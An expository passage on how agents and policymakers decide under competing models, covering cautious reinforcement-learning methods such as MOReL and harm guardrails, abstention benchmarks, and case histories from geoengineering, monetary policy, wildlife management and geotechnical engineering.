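At a probability of 4 per cent, the choice depends heavily on how much acting would lose under B. Acting is best only if that loss is less than 173, so an agent that can't rule out a loss twice its estimate should hedge. The loss from abstaining hardly matters at this probability, although it would matter a lot at 40 per cent.

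The agent should also split and merge its models to see whether the choice changes, because the way it describes them is partly arbitrary. It should then add a model under which the fallback fails, like the unlisted model C in the earlier example.

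## Simulations and benchmark tests of cautious agents

An agent that abstains rarely finds out whether it was right to. In a simulation, researchers know the true model, so they can measure how much the agent lost by being cautious and how much harm it avoided.

### Keeping the fallback where data are thin

Petrik and colleagues want the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over a fallback. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so they tested their approximate method, which assumes that the agent knows exactly what the fallback's own actions do. They compared it with three alternatives:

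- The agent trusts its estimated model and plans as if that model were exact.
- It uses standard robust planning, and switches only if the new policy's worst case beats the fallback's best case.
- It plans with the estimated model but subtracts a penalty from each reward. The penalty is γR/(1 − γ) times the possible error in the transition probabilities, where R is the largest reward.

The penalty is severe. With γ = 0.9, a largest reward of 5 and a possible error of only 0.1, it comes to 4.5.

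The first test problem simulates customers using a website. Its 36 states form a grid of 12 stages of a visit and three levels of customer satisfaction. The agent can try to move the customer in four directions, and moves between stages fail with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the level of satisfaction. The fallback is the policy that would be best if satisfaction didn't matter.

Petrik and colleagues varied the amount of data and averaged the results over 40 runs. With few samples, the agent that planned as if its estimated model were correct could do much worse than the fallback. The approximate method did much better than the other three because it kept the fallback wherever the possible error was large and changed only the actions it had good data on.

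Standard robust planning can only accept or reject the new policy as a whole. According to the error formula, at 95 per cent confidence, such an agent needs 17 observations of each of the 144 combinations of state and action before it can rule out any next-state probabilities. If the samples are spread evenly, that takes about 2,400 observations in total.

The approximate method ignores errors about the fallback mainly because most data usually come from using it. In this test, the data came from choosing actions at random, so the agent knew no more about the fallback's actions than about any others. This made the test harder for the method. It still produced safe policies, although an average over 40 runs can hide a few bad ones.

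In the second problem, the agent buys and sells electricity and stores it in a battery. Engineers can model the battery with confidence, so the agent only has to learn how prices move between 10 levels, instead of learning about 1,000 combinations of state and action separately. By the same formula, seven observations at each price level are enough to start ruling models out. The fallback was the best policy for a cruder model with three price levels. Over five runs, the approximate method did best in most cases. Low prices were common in the data and high prices were rare, which again favoured a method that could improve some decisions and leave others unchanged.

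The method treats price movements as certain when the agent follows the fallback and as uncertain when it doesn't, even though prices move in the same way whatever the agent does. This inconsistency biases the agent towards the fallback, and that bias is reasonable only if the fallback is tolerable.

### What robustness costs when the baseline model is right

Standard robust planning sacrifices some performance even when the baseline model is accurate. For each of two small problems, Goyal and Grand-Clement computed the best plan for a baseline model (here called the ordinary plan) and set its value under that model at 100. They then computed robust plans that allow each transition probability to be wrong by up to 5, 7 or 9 percentage points, with a limit on the total error.

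In one problem, the agent decides when to repair a machine. The machine earns 20 per round until it breaks down and nothing afterwards. During a repair it earns 18 or 10, depending on the repair's length. In the other problem, a doctor chooses between no drug, a low dose and a high dose for a patient whose health has five levels. The rewards are 10, 8 and 6 per round respectively, because stronger treatment is more invasive, and the reward after death is 0.

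The table uses their results for rectangular credible sets, in which the worst case can occur separately in each state.

| Problem | Possible error | Loss if the baseline is right | Improvement in the worst case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5 points | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Machine | 7 points | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Machine | 9 points | 2.19 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Patient | 5 points | 8.52 | 6.34 | 0.57 |
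| Patient | 7 points | 8.65 | 7.02 | 0.55 |
| Patient | 9 points | 10.44 | 7.18 | 0.59 |

In every row, the robust plan lowers the result under the baseline by more than it raises the guaranteed minimum. The last column assumes that either the baseline or the model that is worst for the ordinary plan is true. It gives the probability of the bad model above which the robust plan has the higher expected value. These figures are upper limits, because the robust plan may gain more under the bad model than it adds to the guaranteed minimum. Even so, an agent that gave the bad model a 4 per cent chance would need much larger gains to justify the robust plan on expected value.

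With errors of up to 9 points, the ordinary plan's worst case is 85.5 for the machine but 31.5 for the patient. A machine that breaks down can be repaired, whereas a small increase in the risk of death accumulates over every later round. For example, at the discount factor of 0.95 used here, earning 10 per round is worth 200 if the patient never dies, but only about 74 if the patient has a 9 per cent chance of dying in each round.

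Goyal and Grand-Clement also computed robust plans for factor sets, in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions. For the machine, the robust plan was always identical to the ordinary plan. For the patient, it lost 7.08 under the baseline at both 7 and 9 points, and improved the worst case by only 0.55 and 0.93 respectively. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that factor sets are less conservative, but the later proof by Grand-Clément and colleagues implies that the difference comes from the models each set leaves out, not from linking the states.

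The true model may not be the worst one, so Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 models at random around the baseline. For the machine, with independent errors of up to 9 points, the ordinary plan averaged 97.6 and the rectangular robust plan 95.8. For the patient, with errors of up to 5 points, the factor-set plan matched the ordinary plan's scores under both the baseline and the worst case. Under the random models, it averaged 82.1 and the rectangular robust plan averaged 74.5.

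The robust plan made the patient's results less variable. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 with the robust plan and 9.2 with the other. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the robust plan is better only in about the worst 2 per cent of results. That improvement may justify using it when the worst results are deaths, but an agent that plans this way will usually do worse.

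These results agree with a finding that Chris Gaskett reported in 2003, that extreme pessimism did more harm than good for a learning agent.

### Halting where learned models disagree

In these problems, people supplied the baseline and the size of the possible errors. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent has to learn its models from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot run experiments, so it may have several models that fit the record and no way to find out which is right.

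Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a method for this problem that avoids situations where the agent's models disagree. The agent goes through five steps:

1. It trains four neural networks on the record to predict the next state. The networks start from different random settings and see the data in different orders.
2. For each combination of state and action, it finds the largest distance between any two of the four predictions.
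3. If that distance is above a threshold, it marks the combination as unknown.
4. It builds a pessimistic model in which every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT, and it receives a reward of −κ there in every round.
5. It plans in this pessimistic model by ordinary methods.

Suppose the four networks predict that a robot will move 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.3 metres. The largest distance between any two predictions is 0.3 metres, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the combination counts as unknown. If κ is 10 and γ is 0.9, the penalties from the next round onwards have a present value of −90. The agent will choose the action only if it has no better option.

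This is easier than computing a worst case over many models, because the agent plans in only one. But the method measures only how far apart the predictions are, so the agent goes to HALT even when two networks predict very different but equally good results. The threshold also causes a sudden jump, like a cut-off on posterior probability, since a slight increase in disagreement can turn a normal reward into a permanent penalty.

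Kidambi and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version, in which the agent marks a combination as known only if it can be sure that its model is accurate there. Accurate means that the model's probability for any event is within α of the true one. If the agent also knows how likely each starting state is, a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

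where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in a round. With R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.8, on a scale that runs from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the guarantee tells the agent almost nothing. For an agent that looks far ahead, even an error of 1 per cent per step is too large.

The MOReL paper also proves that if the record leaves out situations that the best policy would enter, there are problems in which every offline method does substantially worse than that policy. With enough data and good planning, however, MOReL should do at least about as well as the policy that produced the record.

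### What MOReL achieved

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots that learn to move. Each record covered a million time steps. The first table column gives the approximate score of the partly trained policy that produced the main record. The last column gives MOReL's score when the record came from an untrained policy that moved at random.

| Robot | Policy in the record | Best earlier method | MOReL | MOReL with a random record |
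|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,000 | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

The agent avoided unfamiliar situations but still did much better than the policy it learned from. To do so, it had to find better ways of combining familiar movements. When the record came from random movements, it contained fewer useful situations, and all four scores fell sharply.

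MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and record, and the next best method had it in five. On a second set of 12 tests called D4RL, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, MOReL averaged 64.4. Two other methods from 2020, CQL and MOPO, averaged 54.9 and 36.6. MOPO also learns several models, but it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, which is milder than sending the agent to HALT. It did better than MOReL on all four HalfCheetah tests and worse on the other eight.

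These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with an incautious agent is still useful. Kidambi and colleagues trained an agent on the same records without the HALT state. At its best, it often matched the leading methods that don't learn a model. But for three of the robots, its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of improvement, because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the learned model. With the HALT state, training was stable, and the agent's predicted value never greatly exceeded the value it obtained.

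That stability matters more than the peak score for an agent that can't test its policy. A researcher with a simulator can see when performance starts to fall and keep an earlier version, but an agent with only a record can't see the decline, and its own model predicts that performance is still improving.

The experiments measured average reward over five training runs, and a robot that fell over in the simulation could start again. The results are therefore evidence that caution protects an agent from its own optimistic errors, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters, which might not have occurred in five runs.

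### Whether disagreement reveals error

MOReL assumes that its networks will disagree where they are wrong. They may not, because all four have the same design and learn from the same record. If each network is wrong about one situation in ten and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong together in only one situation in 10,000. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a danger missing from the record, all four could be wrong together in one situation in ten, and they might agree perfectly.

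Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well different measures of disagreement track real error. They first trained networks on data from one policy and tested them on data from other policies. Then they trained policies without any penalty, so that the policies could exploit the networks. They took the five with the most inflated predicted rewards and replayed each predicted step in the true simulator to see the actual result.

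The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks all the situations correctly by error, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than chance.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies | Hopper, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
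| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities given to one next state | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Relative entropy between one network and the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Disagreement between the networks is therefore a sign of error if the agent measures it suitably. MOReL's measure did nearly as well as the best one, a standard deviation that combines the spread between networks with the randomness each network predicts. The last two measures, which compare the networks' full probability distributions, were much less reliable.

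For HalfCheetah, the warning signal was clearly weaker when a policy had exploited the model, which is when the agent most needs it. A planner tends to choose actions that its model overrates, so it tends to find the errors that the signal misses. In the exploited models, the linear correlation between MOReL's measure of disagreement and the true error was 0.52 for HalfCheetah and 0.55 for Hopper, so disagreement accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in error.

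Lu and colleagues also found that successful uncertainty measures can assign low uncertainty to situations far from any in the recorded data. This is useful if the networks have learned something general, such as how a joint moves, but dangerous if they share a mistake. The agent can't tell which is the case from the networks' agreement alone.

The choice of settings also matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues improved on an earlier method by 43 per cent by using one value of a setting across all tests, even though the method's designers had already tuned it. They also found that agents usually did better when they planned further ahead inside the model with larger penalties for uncertainty. Other researchers reported better results when they stopped using model uncertainty and directly lowered the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether that advantage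 comes from poorly calibrated uncertainty, details of the software or a general limit of pessimistic models.

Tuning is a problem for an agent that can't experiment. If researchers choose the disagreement threshold by trying policies in the true environment, they are running the tests that the agent was supposed to do without. An agent facing an irreversible action would have to set its threshold from recorded data alone, or from similar problems where mistakes do little harm.

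### Guardrails on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues derived a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is above a limit C under at least one plausible theory. They tested it on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The reward from a single pull varies around the arm's average with a standard deviation of 1.

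The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, so an agent that seeks high rewards tends to favour the dangerous arms. An episode ends when the machine explodes, when the guardrail blocks every arm, or after 25 pulls.

Bengio and colleagues set the explosion threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. An arm that averages 2 then explodes on about 1.7 per cent of pulls, one that averages 3 on about 13 per cent, and one that averages 4 on about 45 per cent.

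They compared four ways of estimating the probability of harm:

- The first takes the highest estimate from any theory in the plausible set, whose size depends on α.
- The second uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm.
- The third averages over all theories, weighted by posterior probability.
- The fourth cheats by using the true theory.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, though it allowed almost no deaths when C was small enough. At 0.1, it would have blocked arms that average 3 but allowed arms that average 2, and 25 pulls of an arm that averages 2 cause an explosion about 35 per cent of the time.

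Over 10,000 episodes, the plausible-set guardrail went from blocking almost everything to allowing frequent deaths as α rose from near 0 to near 1. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a small α, although its proof requires independent observations and the observations in this problem aren't independent.

For intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Planning for the worst plausible theory therefore had no clear advantage over averaging. But the test favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The agent's probabilities were therefore correct from the start. A harder test would give the agent a misleading prior, since protection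 against a bad prior is the main reason to plan for the worst case.

The measures were deaths and reward, not the share of harmful and harmless actions that each guardrail blocked. In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues compared the plausible-set estimate with the true probability of harm for an agent that chose arms at random. Even when α was large, the estimate was too high much more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, and most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions.

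Checking only how often the estimate was too high would therefore mislead an operator, because overestimating the risk of safer actions doesn't make up for underestimating the risk of the most dangerous ones. The theorem gives no guarantee at these settings either, because with 1,024 equally probable lists it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001. To guarantee 95 per cent reliability, α would have to be below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is likely to block nearly everything.

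### What abstention benchmarks can show

These experiments build caution into the agent. Benchmarks such as *AgentAbstain* instead test whether existing AI agents hold back when they should.

How often an agent should abstain depends on how bad its errors are. If a person asks a robot for "the cup" and there are two, a guess is right about half the time. By Chow's rule, the robot should ask only if asking is less than half as bad as a wrong guess. Fetching the wrong cup does little harm, so an agent that rarely abstains isn't necessarily reckless. If there is no cup, every guess is wrong, so the robot should abstain unless a wrong guess is less bad than asking.

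Such benchmarks test how agents respond to faulty or risky instructions, rather than to disagreement between models about what an action will do. When models disagree, an instruction can be clear and the agent can still be unsure whether carrying it out would cause harm. A high score would not show that an agent could recognise this uncertainty or weigh it correctly. A low score is more informative, since an agent that carries on when the object it needs is missing has overlooked a problem that is much easier to detect.

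Interpreting the abstention rate also requires knowing how often the agent refuses sound instructions, because an agent that refused everything would abstain in every faulty case. Similarly, a guardrail with α near 0 prevents most explosions by blocking almost every arm.

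## The record in climate, monetary policy, wildlife management and engineering

Outside a simulation, people can almost never rerun the same episode under a different policy, so a case history usually shows only what happened under the option they chose. If a regulator refuses to license a reactor, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. If an engineer strengthens a wall and it stands, the weaker wall might have stood too. Disasters also lead to public inquiries, while needless caution rarely does, so historians have better evidence of recklessness than of excessive caution.

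Real cases show which tests people considered, what those tests would have cost and how people decided without them. But much of the evidence on climate and monetary policy is about policies that researchers computed and nobody carried out.

### Testing solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles released into the upper atmosphere. Scientists disagree about how strongly temperatures would respond and how much rainfall would shift. In 2010 Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could test these effects without full-scale implementation.

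MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, checked that claim in a climate model by making sunlight rise and fall in cycles of 2 to 64 years. A test of this kind switches the dimming on and off, because a small steady change is hard to tell apart from other trends. Its accuracy depends on its strength *u*, in watts per square metre, and its length *N*, in years:

standard error ÷ size of the response = 1 / (*s* × *u* × √*N*)

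Here *s* measures how clearly the response stands out from natural variation. The table shows how long a test would have to run, given their values of *s*, for the standard error to fall to half the response. For comparison, doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre.

| Response | *s* | Years at 1 watt | Years at 0.4 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 36 |
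| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 57 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 230 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 343 |

Halving the strength of the test quadruples the time needed, so the total dimming over the years doubles. Shrinking this test therefore reduces the information faster than the harm, whereas shrinking a useful pilot reduces the harm faster.

A decade-long test at 0.4 watts, about a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would leave a standard error almost as large as the temperature response. MacMynowski and colleagues argue that such a test would still be useful because it could rule out extremes. It would give 90 per cent confidence that a change of 3.7 watts would, over several decades, warm or cool the climate by at most 1.5°C more than estimated. This upper limit on the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide would also help people who never intend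 to use geoengineering.

This bound leaves out the error from extrapolating a short test to a long deployment. Clouds, snow and water vapour respond within a few years, but changes in ocean circulation may not appear until much later. In the model, the temperature response over several decades was about 3.5 times the response to a four-year cycle. By contrast, for a given change in global temperature, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much under a two-year cycle as under a sustained change. A short test could therefore disturb the monsoon more per degree of cooling than the policy it was meant to assess. Volcanic eruptions are poor substitutes for a test for the same reason.

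Even a full deployment of stratospheric aerosols might not settle disagreements about its effects on particular places. *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering* (MacMartin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used 20 simulations of a deployment that held global warming to 1.5°C. The change in global rainfall exceeded natural variation after 11 years, but in many regions the changes in temperature and rainfall were still within natural variation at the end of the century. This is partly reassuring, because a change that is hard to detect is often small, but a country that suffered a drought could probably not establish whether the deployment had caused it.

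These are all simulated tests. The proposed outdoor experiments are far smaller and test how particles or clouds behave, so they could not distinguish between rival models of the climate's response. Several have met strong opposition. The Swedish Space Corporation called off an equipment flight for Harvard University's SCoPEx project in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles. Also in 2024, the city of Alameda in California stopped a University of Washington team that was spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor experiments.

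The present policy is not to deploy solar geoengineering. Unlike the null action in the worked case, this isn't harmless, because the climate continues to warm. Waiting also leaves less time for testing. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that a government that wanted the option by 2050 would have to begin tests decades earlier or decide without the results.

### What a monetary experiment would have been worth

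In the 1960s many economists believed that a central bank could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation, a view associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. If he was right, a policy of steady, predictable inflation would not lower unemployment.

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, turned the Lucas and Samuelson-Solow views into two small models. The two fitted US data from 1948 to early 1963 almost equally well but led to very different policies. Under the Lucas model the central bank should aim for zero inflation, while under the Samuelson-Solow model it should raise inflation when unemployment is high.

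The bank could experiment by varying inflation and seeing whether unemployment responded. Cogley and colleagues compared two policies to estimate the value of doing this deliberately. Under the first, the bank takes into account that its choice of inflation affects what it will learn, and so experiments deliberately. Under the second, it updates its beliefs as data arrive but makes each decision as if those beliefs would never change again. The difference between the two policies' expected losses is the value of deliberate experimentation, and in the main calculation it was always less than about 0.5 per cent of the total expected loss.

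The second bank lost so little because it also learned which model was true. Random shocks to inflation acted as natural experiments, and a bank that gave the Samuelson-Solow model some weight varied inflation anyway. The table shows the median time each bank took to become 99% certain of the true model when unemployment started at its natural rate.

| True model | Initial probability of Samuelson-Solow | Years with deliberate experiments | Years without |
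|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson-Solow | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| Lucas | 50% | 22 | 23 |
| Samuelson-Solow | 1% | 62 | 67 |
| Lucas | 99% | 24 | 27 |

A central bank that wrongly believed the Lucas model learned most slowly, because it kept expected inflation near zero and had to rely on shocks to reveal its mistake. Permanent abstention creates a more severe form of this trap.

Deliberate experiments made inflation more volatile. In some simulations where the bank cared more about inflation, the standard deviation of inflation was about 60 per cent as large without deliberate experiments as with them. But the experimenting bank abandoned a false belief in the Samuelson-Solow model sooner. When the Lucas model was true, average inflation over ten years was up to about 40 per cent higher without deliberate experiments.

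Lucas himself opposed large social experiments, and Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought that nobody should experiment on a real economy just to improve statistical estimates. The calculation supports them in this case, but for the narrower reason that ordinary policy already produced most of the information. The problem was also easy because the bank was assumed to have only two models and to know every number in them. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with broader doubts would find learning much harder.

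In a later version, *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008) assumed the bank feared that both models, and the probabilities it gave them, were wrong. The two fears changed the best policy in different ways, so advice to "be robust" is incomplete until the bank decides which fear to address.

### Why the Federal Reserve may have delayed

U.S. inflation stayed high throughout the 1970s, although the evidence for Lucas's view was strong by the middle of the decade. *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (Cogley and Sargent, 2004) proposes caution about improbable models as the explanation.

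The simulated central bank uses three models. The Samuelson-Solow model has a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, a model inspired by Solow and James Tobin has only a temporary one, and the Lucas-Sargent model has none that policy can exploit. Each quarter the bank updates the models' probabilities and chooses the policy that minimises its expected loss. The probability of the Lucas-Sargent model starts at 1 per cent, reaches about 50 per cent by 1973 and is close to 100 per cent by 1975. The best policy under that model is always zero inflation, yet the bank keeps inflation high. At the end of 1975, for example, it plans to lower inflation from 7.75 to only 6.25 per cent over two years.

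The other two models explain the delay. For most of the time before 1985, at least one of them predicted that a zero-inflation rule would make unemployment unstable and the expected loss infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so a bank that maximised expected utility behaved much like a maximin agent. Raising the initial probability of the Solow-Tobin model from 1 to 60 per cent hardly changed the recommendations for the 1970s, because the same model was still the worst.

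That infinity is partly an artefact of the bank evaluating each quarter's rule as if it were permanent, even though the bank will revise it the next quarter. A real central bank would abandon zero inflation long before unemployment grew without limit. Discounting the future more heavily reduces the problem, but Cogley and Sargent calculate that eliminating it would take a discount rate of about 45 per cent per quarter. Excluding models below a cut-off probability would also eliminate it. Cogley and Sargent mention such a rule but do not use it.

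The bad models had serious supporters at the time. The economist Arthur Okun estimated in 1978 that using a recession to lower inflation by one percentage point would cost about $200 billion in lost production, roughly 10 per cent of a year's output. A central bank that took such estimates seriously had a reason to move slowly, even if it thought they were probably wrong.

But the calculation shows only that caution *could* have produced the delay. The computed inflation rate was often higher and more volatile than actual inflation, with an extreme jump in 1975. Other economists attribute the delay to the Federal Reserve's mistaken estimates of the natural rate of unemployment or to its motives. Ellison and Sargent (2009) offer some indirect support for caution as the explanation. They interpret the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy committee as worst-case scenarios used to design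 robust decisions, which would explain why those forecasts differed from the staff's. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a gloomy forecast reflects deliberate worst-case planning, ordinary pessimism or error.

The Federal Reserve eventually tightened policy sharply after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982, and inflation fell below 4 per cent the following year. The recession was severe, but unemployment was less than half its Depression peak. This outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had acted in 1975, when expectations and oil prices were different.

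### When doubt calls for smaller moves, and when for larger ones

A central bank usually has to choose how far to move its interest rate, not just whether to move it. William Brainard showed in 1967 that doubt about the effect of a policy is a reason to use less of it. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple version. Suppose inflation will miss its target by *x* unless the bank acts, and raising the interest rate by *r* lowers inflation by *r* times an uncertain number with average *k* and variance σ². If the bank wants to minimise the expected square of the miss, it minimises

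(*x* − *kr*)² + σ²*r*²

and should therefore set

*r* = *kx* / (*k*² + σ²)

If *x* is 2 points, *k* is 1 and there is no doubt about *k*, the bank raises the rate by 2 points. If σ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 1.6 points. It then expects to miss its target by 0.4 points, but the result is less variable, and the expected loss is 0.8 instead of the 1 it would be with a 2-point rise. Doubt about other influences on inflation doesn't change the size of the rise, because a smaller move doesn't reduce that doubt.

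Early work on robust control often found that model uncertainty calls for more aggressive policy. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, computed minimax policies for a two-equation model of the US economy. In most but not all cases, these were more aggressive than the best policy without model uncertainty.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank dislikes changing its interest rate and counts a change of *r* as a loss of *r*². Whatever gap it leaves will be multiplied by an uncertain number ρ before it can act again, so its total loss is

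*r*² + [ρ(2 − *r*)]²

If ρ is 1, the best move is 1 point. If ρ could be anything from 0 to 2, the worst case for any move below 2 points is ρ = 2, and a minimax bank moves by 1.6 points. The bank acts more strongly because the danger is letting inflation persist, rather than the policy's own effect as in Brainard's example.

A robust policy can also be to do nothing. Suppose in Brainard's example each point on the interest rate might lower inflation by as much as 2.5 points or raise it by 0.5. Any move could then make the miss larger than 2 points, so a minimax bank leaves the rate alone. Barlevy concludes that aggressiveness comes from the models early researchers studied rather than from robustness itself. Expected-value policies vary in the same way. In the example with ρ, a bank that thought every value from 0 to 2 equally likely would move by about 1.14 points, more than the 1 point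 it would choose if it were sure of the average.

Economic theory doesn't supply the range of ρ, so a central bank has to get it elsewhere. Barlevy contrasts this with a puzzle from the mathematician Richard Bellman, in which a hiker lost in a forest knows that a straight road lies exactly one mile away but not in which direction. The puzzle specifies the set of possible roads, and the best worst-case route guarantees reaching the road within about 6.4 miles. If the central bank's range for ρ extended to 3, the minimax move would be 1.8 points.

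Economists have tried to use the historical record to limit that range. *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow, 2010) used 46 successive versions of the Federal Reserve's main model to measure the uncertainty policymakers faced. Del Negro and Schorfheide estimated from data how far their model was likely to be wrong and found that much of what it recommended still held: the central bank should respond firmly to inflation, avoid strong responses to the gap between actual and potential output, and change interest rates gradually. The gains from departing from the policy followed under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, were generally small, so much of the disagreement between models mattered little for this choice.

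### Setting duck-hunting rules with four models

Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used competing models to set duck hunting rules each year, under a system called *adaptive harvest management*. The rules are based mainly on the mallard population in the middle of the continent. The models differ on whether hunting adds to other deaths or partly replaces deaths that would have happened anyway, for instance because the surviving birds have more food. They also differ on whether reproduction rises strongly or only weakly when the population is small. If hunting adds to other deaths and reproduction responds weakly, the population can support much less hunting.

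Each model predicts the next spring's population. The Service then compares the predictions with a survey and updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose two equally probable models predict 8 million and 7 million birds, and the survey finds 7.2 million, with a standard error of 0.5 million. That result is 3.3 times as likely under the lower prediction, so the probability of that model rises from 50 to about 77 per cent. The test added little cost because the survey was already part of normal management.

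All four models started with a weight of 25 per cent. After the first year, the two in which hunting replaces other deaths had almost none. But in 2002 the Service revised the models to correct biases in their predictions, and the recalculated weights no longer ruled those two out. The early result had come partly from errors in other parts of the models, which updating by Bayes' rule had counted as evidence about hunting. In later years the weights quite clearly favoured the models with weak changes in reproduction, while the dispute about hunting deaths remained less settled.

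Learning was slow partly because the Service rarely changed the hunting rules. From 1997 into the 2020s, it chose the most liberal rules almost every year, so the data contain few seasons of restricted hunting for comparison. The Service could have alternated strict and liberal seasons to learn faster, though hunters or the duck population would have suffered. In 2002, Fred Johnson, William Kendall and James Dubovsky calculated the value of such deliberate learning and found that the existing approach should perform nearly as well.

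Their conclusion matches the result for monetary policy. In both cases, regular monitoring and natural variation provided evidence without a special experiment. Both calculations assume that the true model is close to one on the list, which the 2002 revision gives a reason to doubt.

### Closing part of a fishery to find out why the catch had changed

On Australia's North West Shelf, managers decided that a deliberate experiment was worth its cost. After years of heavy trawling, valuable emperors and snappers had declined, and less valuable species made up more of the catch. Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues considered four explanations. Overfishing alone might have reduced the valuable fish. The valuable species might suppress the less valuable ones, or the reverse. Or trawl nets might have destroyed the sponges and corals that the valuable fish needed for shelter.

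The best policy depended on which explanation was right. If damage to the seabed was the cause, the best plan was to replace trawling with traps, which do much less damage. If it wasn't, switching to traps would sacrifice part of the catch for little benefit. The existing data could not distinguish between the explanations, because fishing pressure and seabed damage had increased together.

Sainsbury calculated the expected value of several experiments before any began, and managers then divided the area into zones. They closed one to trawling in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. The main loss was the trawl catch from the closed zones. The valuable fish and the small seabed organisms increased in the zone closed first and declined in the open zone. These results favoured the seabed explanation, and managers kept trawling out of much of the area and allowed a trap fishery to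 develop.

The zones let researchers see the results of two policies at once, which was not possible in the other cases. But three zones are a very small sample, and they may have differed in other ways. The larger sponges also grew back more slowly than the researchers expected, so the experiment showed the cause of the decline better than it predicted the recovery time. The approach depended on damage staying within a zone, which would not happen with a migratory duck population, a national economy or the climate.

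### Designing for the "worst credible" ground

Engineers who build on soil have a similar problem, since they can sample only a tiny part of the ground. British guidance from the 1980s on retaining walls describes a *worst credible* value as the worst that the designer realistically believes might occur. A wall designed for that value is safe in most ground, but it may be much stronger and more expensive than necessary.

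The American engineer Ralph Peck described an alternative in a 1969 lecture. His *observational method* has the following main steps:

1. Explore the site enough to know the general nature of the ground.
2. Estimate the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable ones that could plausibly occur.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Calculate what instruments should show under both sets of conditions.
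5. Decide in advance what to do about every significant departure from the design assumptions.
6. Measure during construction, and change the design if the readings require it.

Construction serves as the test of ground conditions. Suppose a wall designed for the worst credible ground costs 100, while one designed for probable ground costs 70, plus another 50 for strengthening if the ground turns out to be bad. Starting with the cheaper wall has the lower expected cost if the probability of bad ground is below 30/50, or 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, its expected cost is 80.

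This assumes the engineer can always act in time. If a collapse costs 2,000 and the probability of bad ground is 20 per cent, the saving disappears once the instruments or the crew fail to prevent about 5 per cent of the collapses that bad ground would otherwise cause. The method therefore suits ground that deforms slowly and gives warning, and is dangerous where failure is sudden. Peck insisted that engineers use it only if the design could change during construction.

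A deep excavation beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed in 2004 and killed four people. Instruments had recorded wall movements beyond the agreed limits, but the project team recalculated the expected movement, raised the limits and continued. A limit chosen in advance is meant to make people stop and strengthen the works, so that they don't have to judge the evidence while a delay is costing them money.

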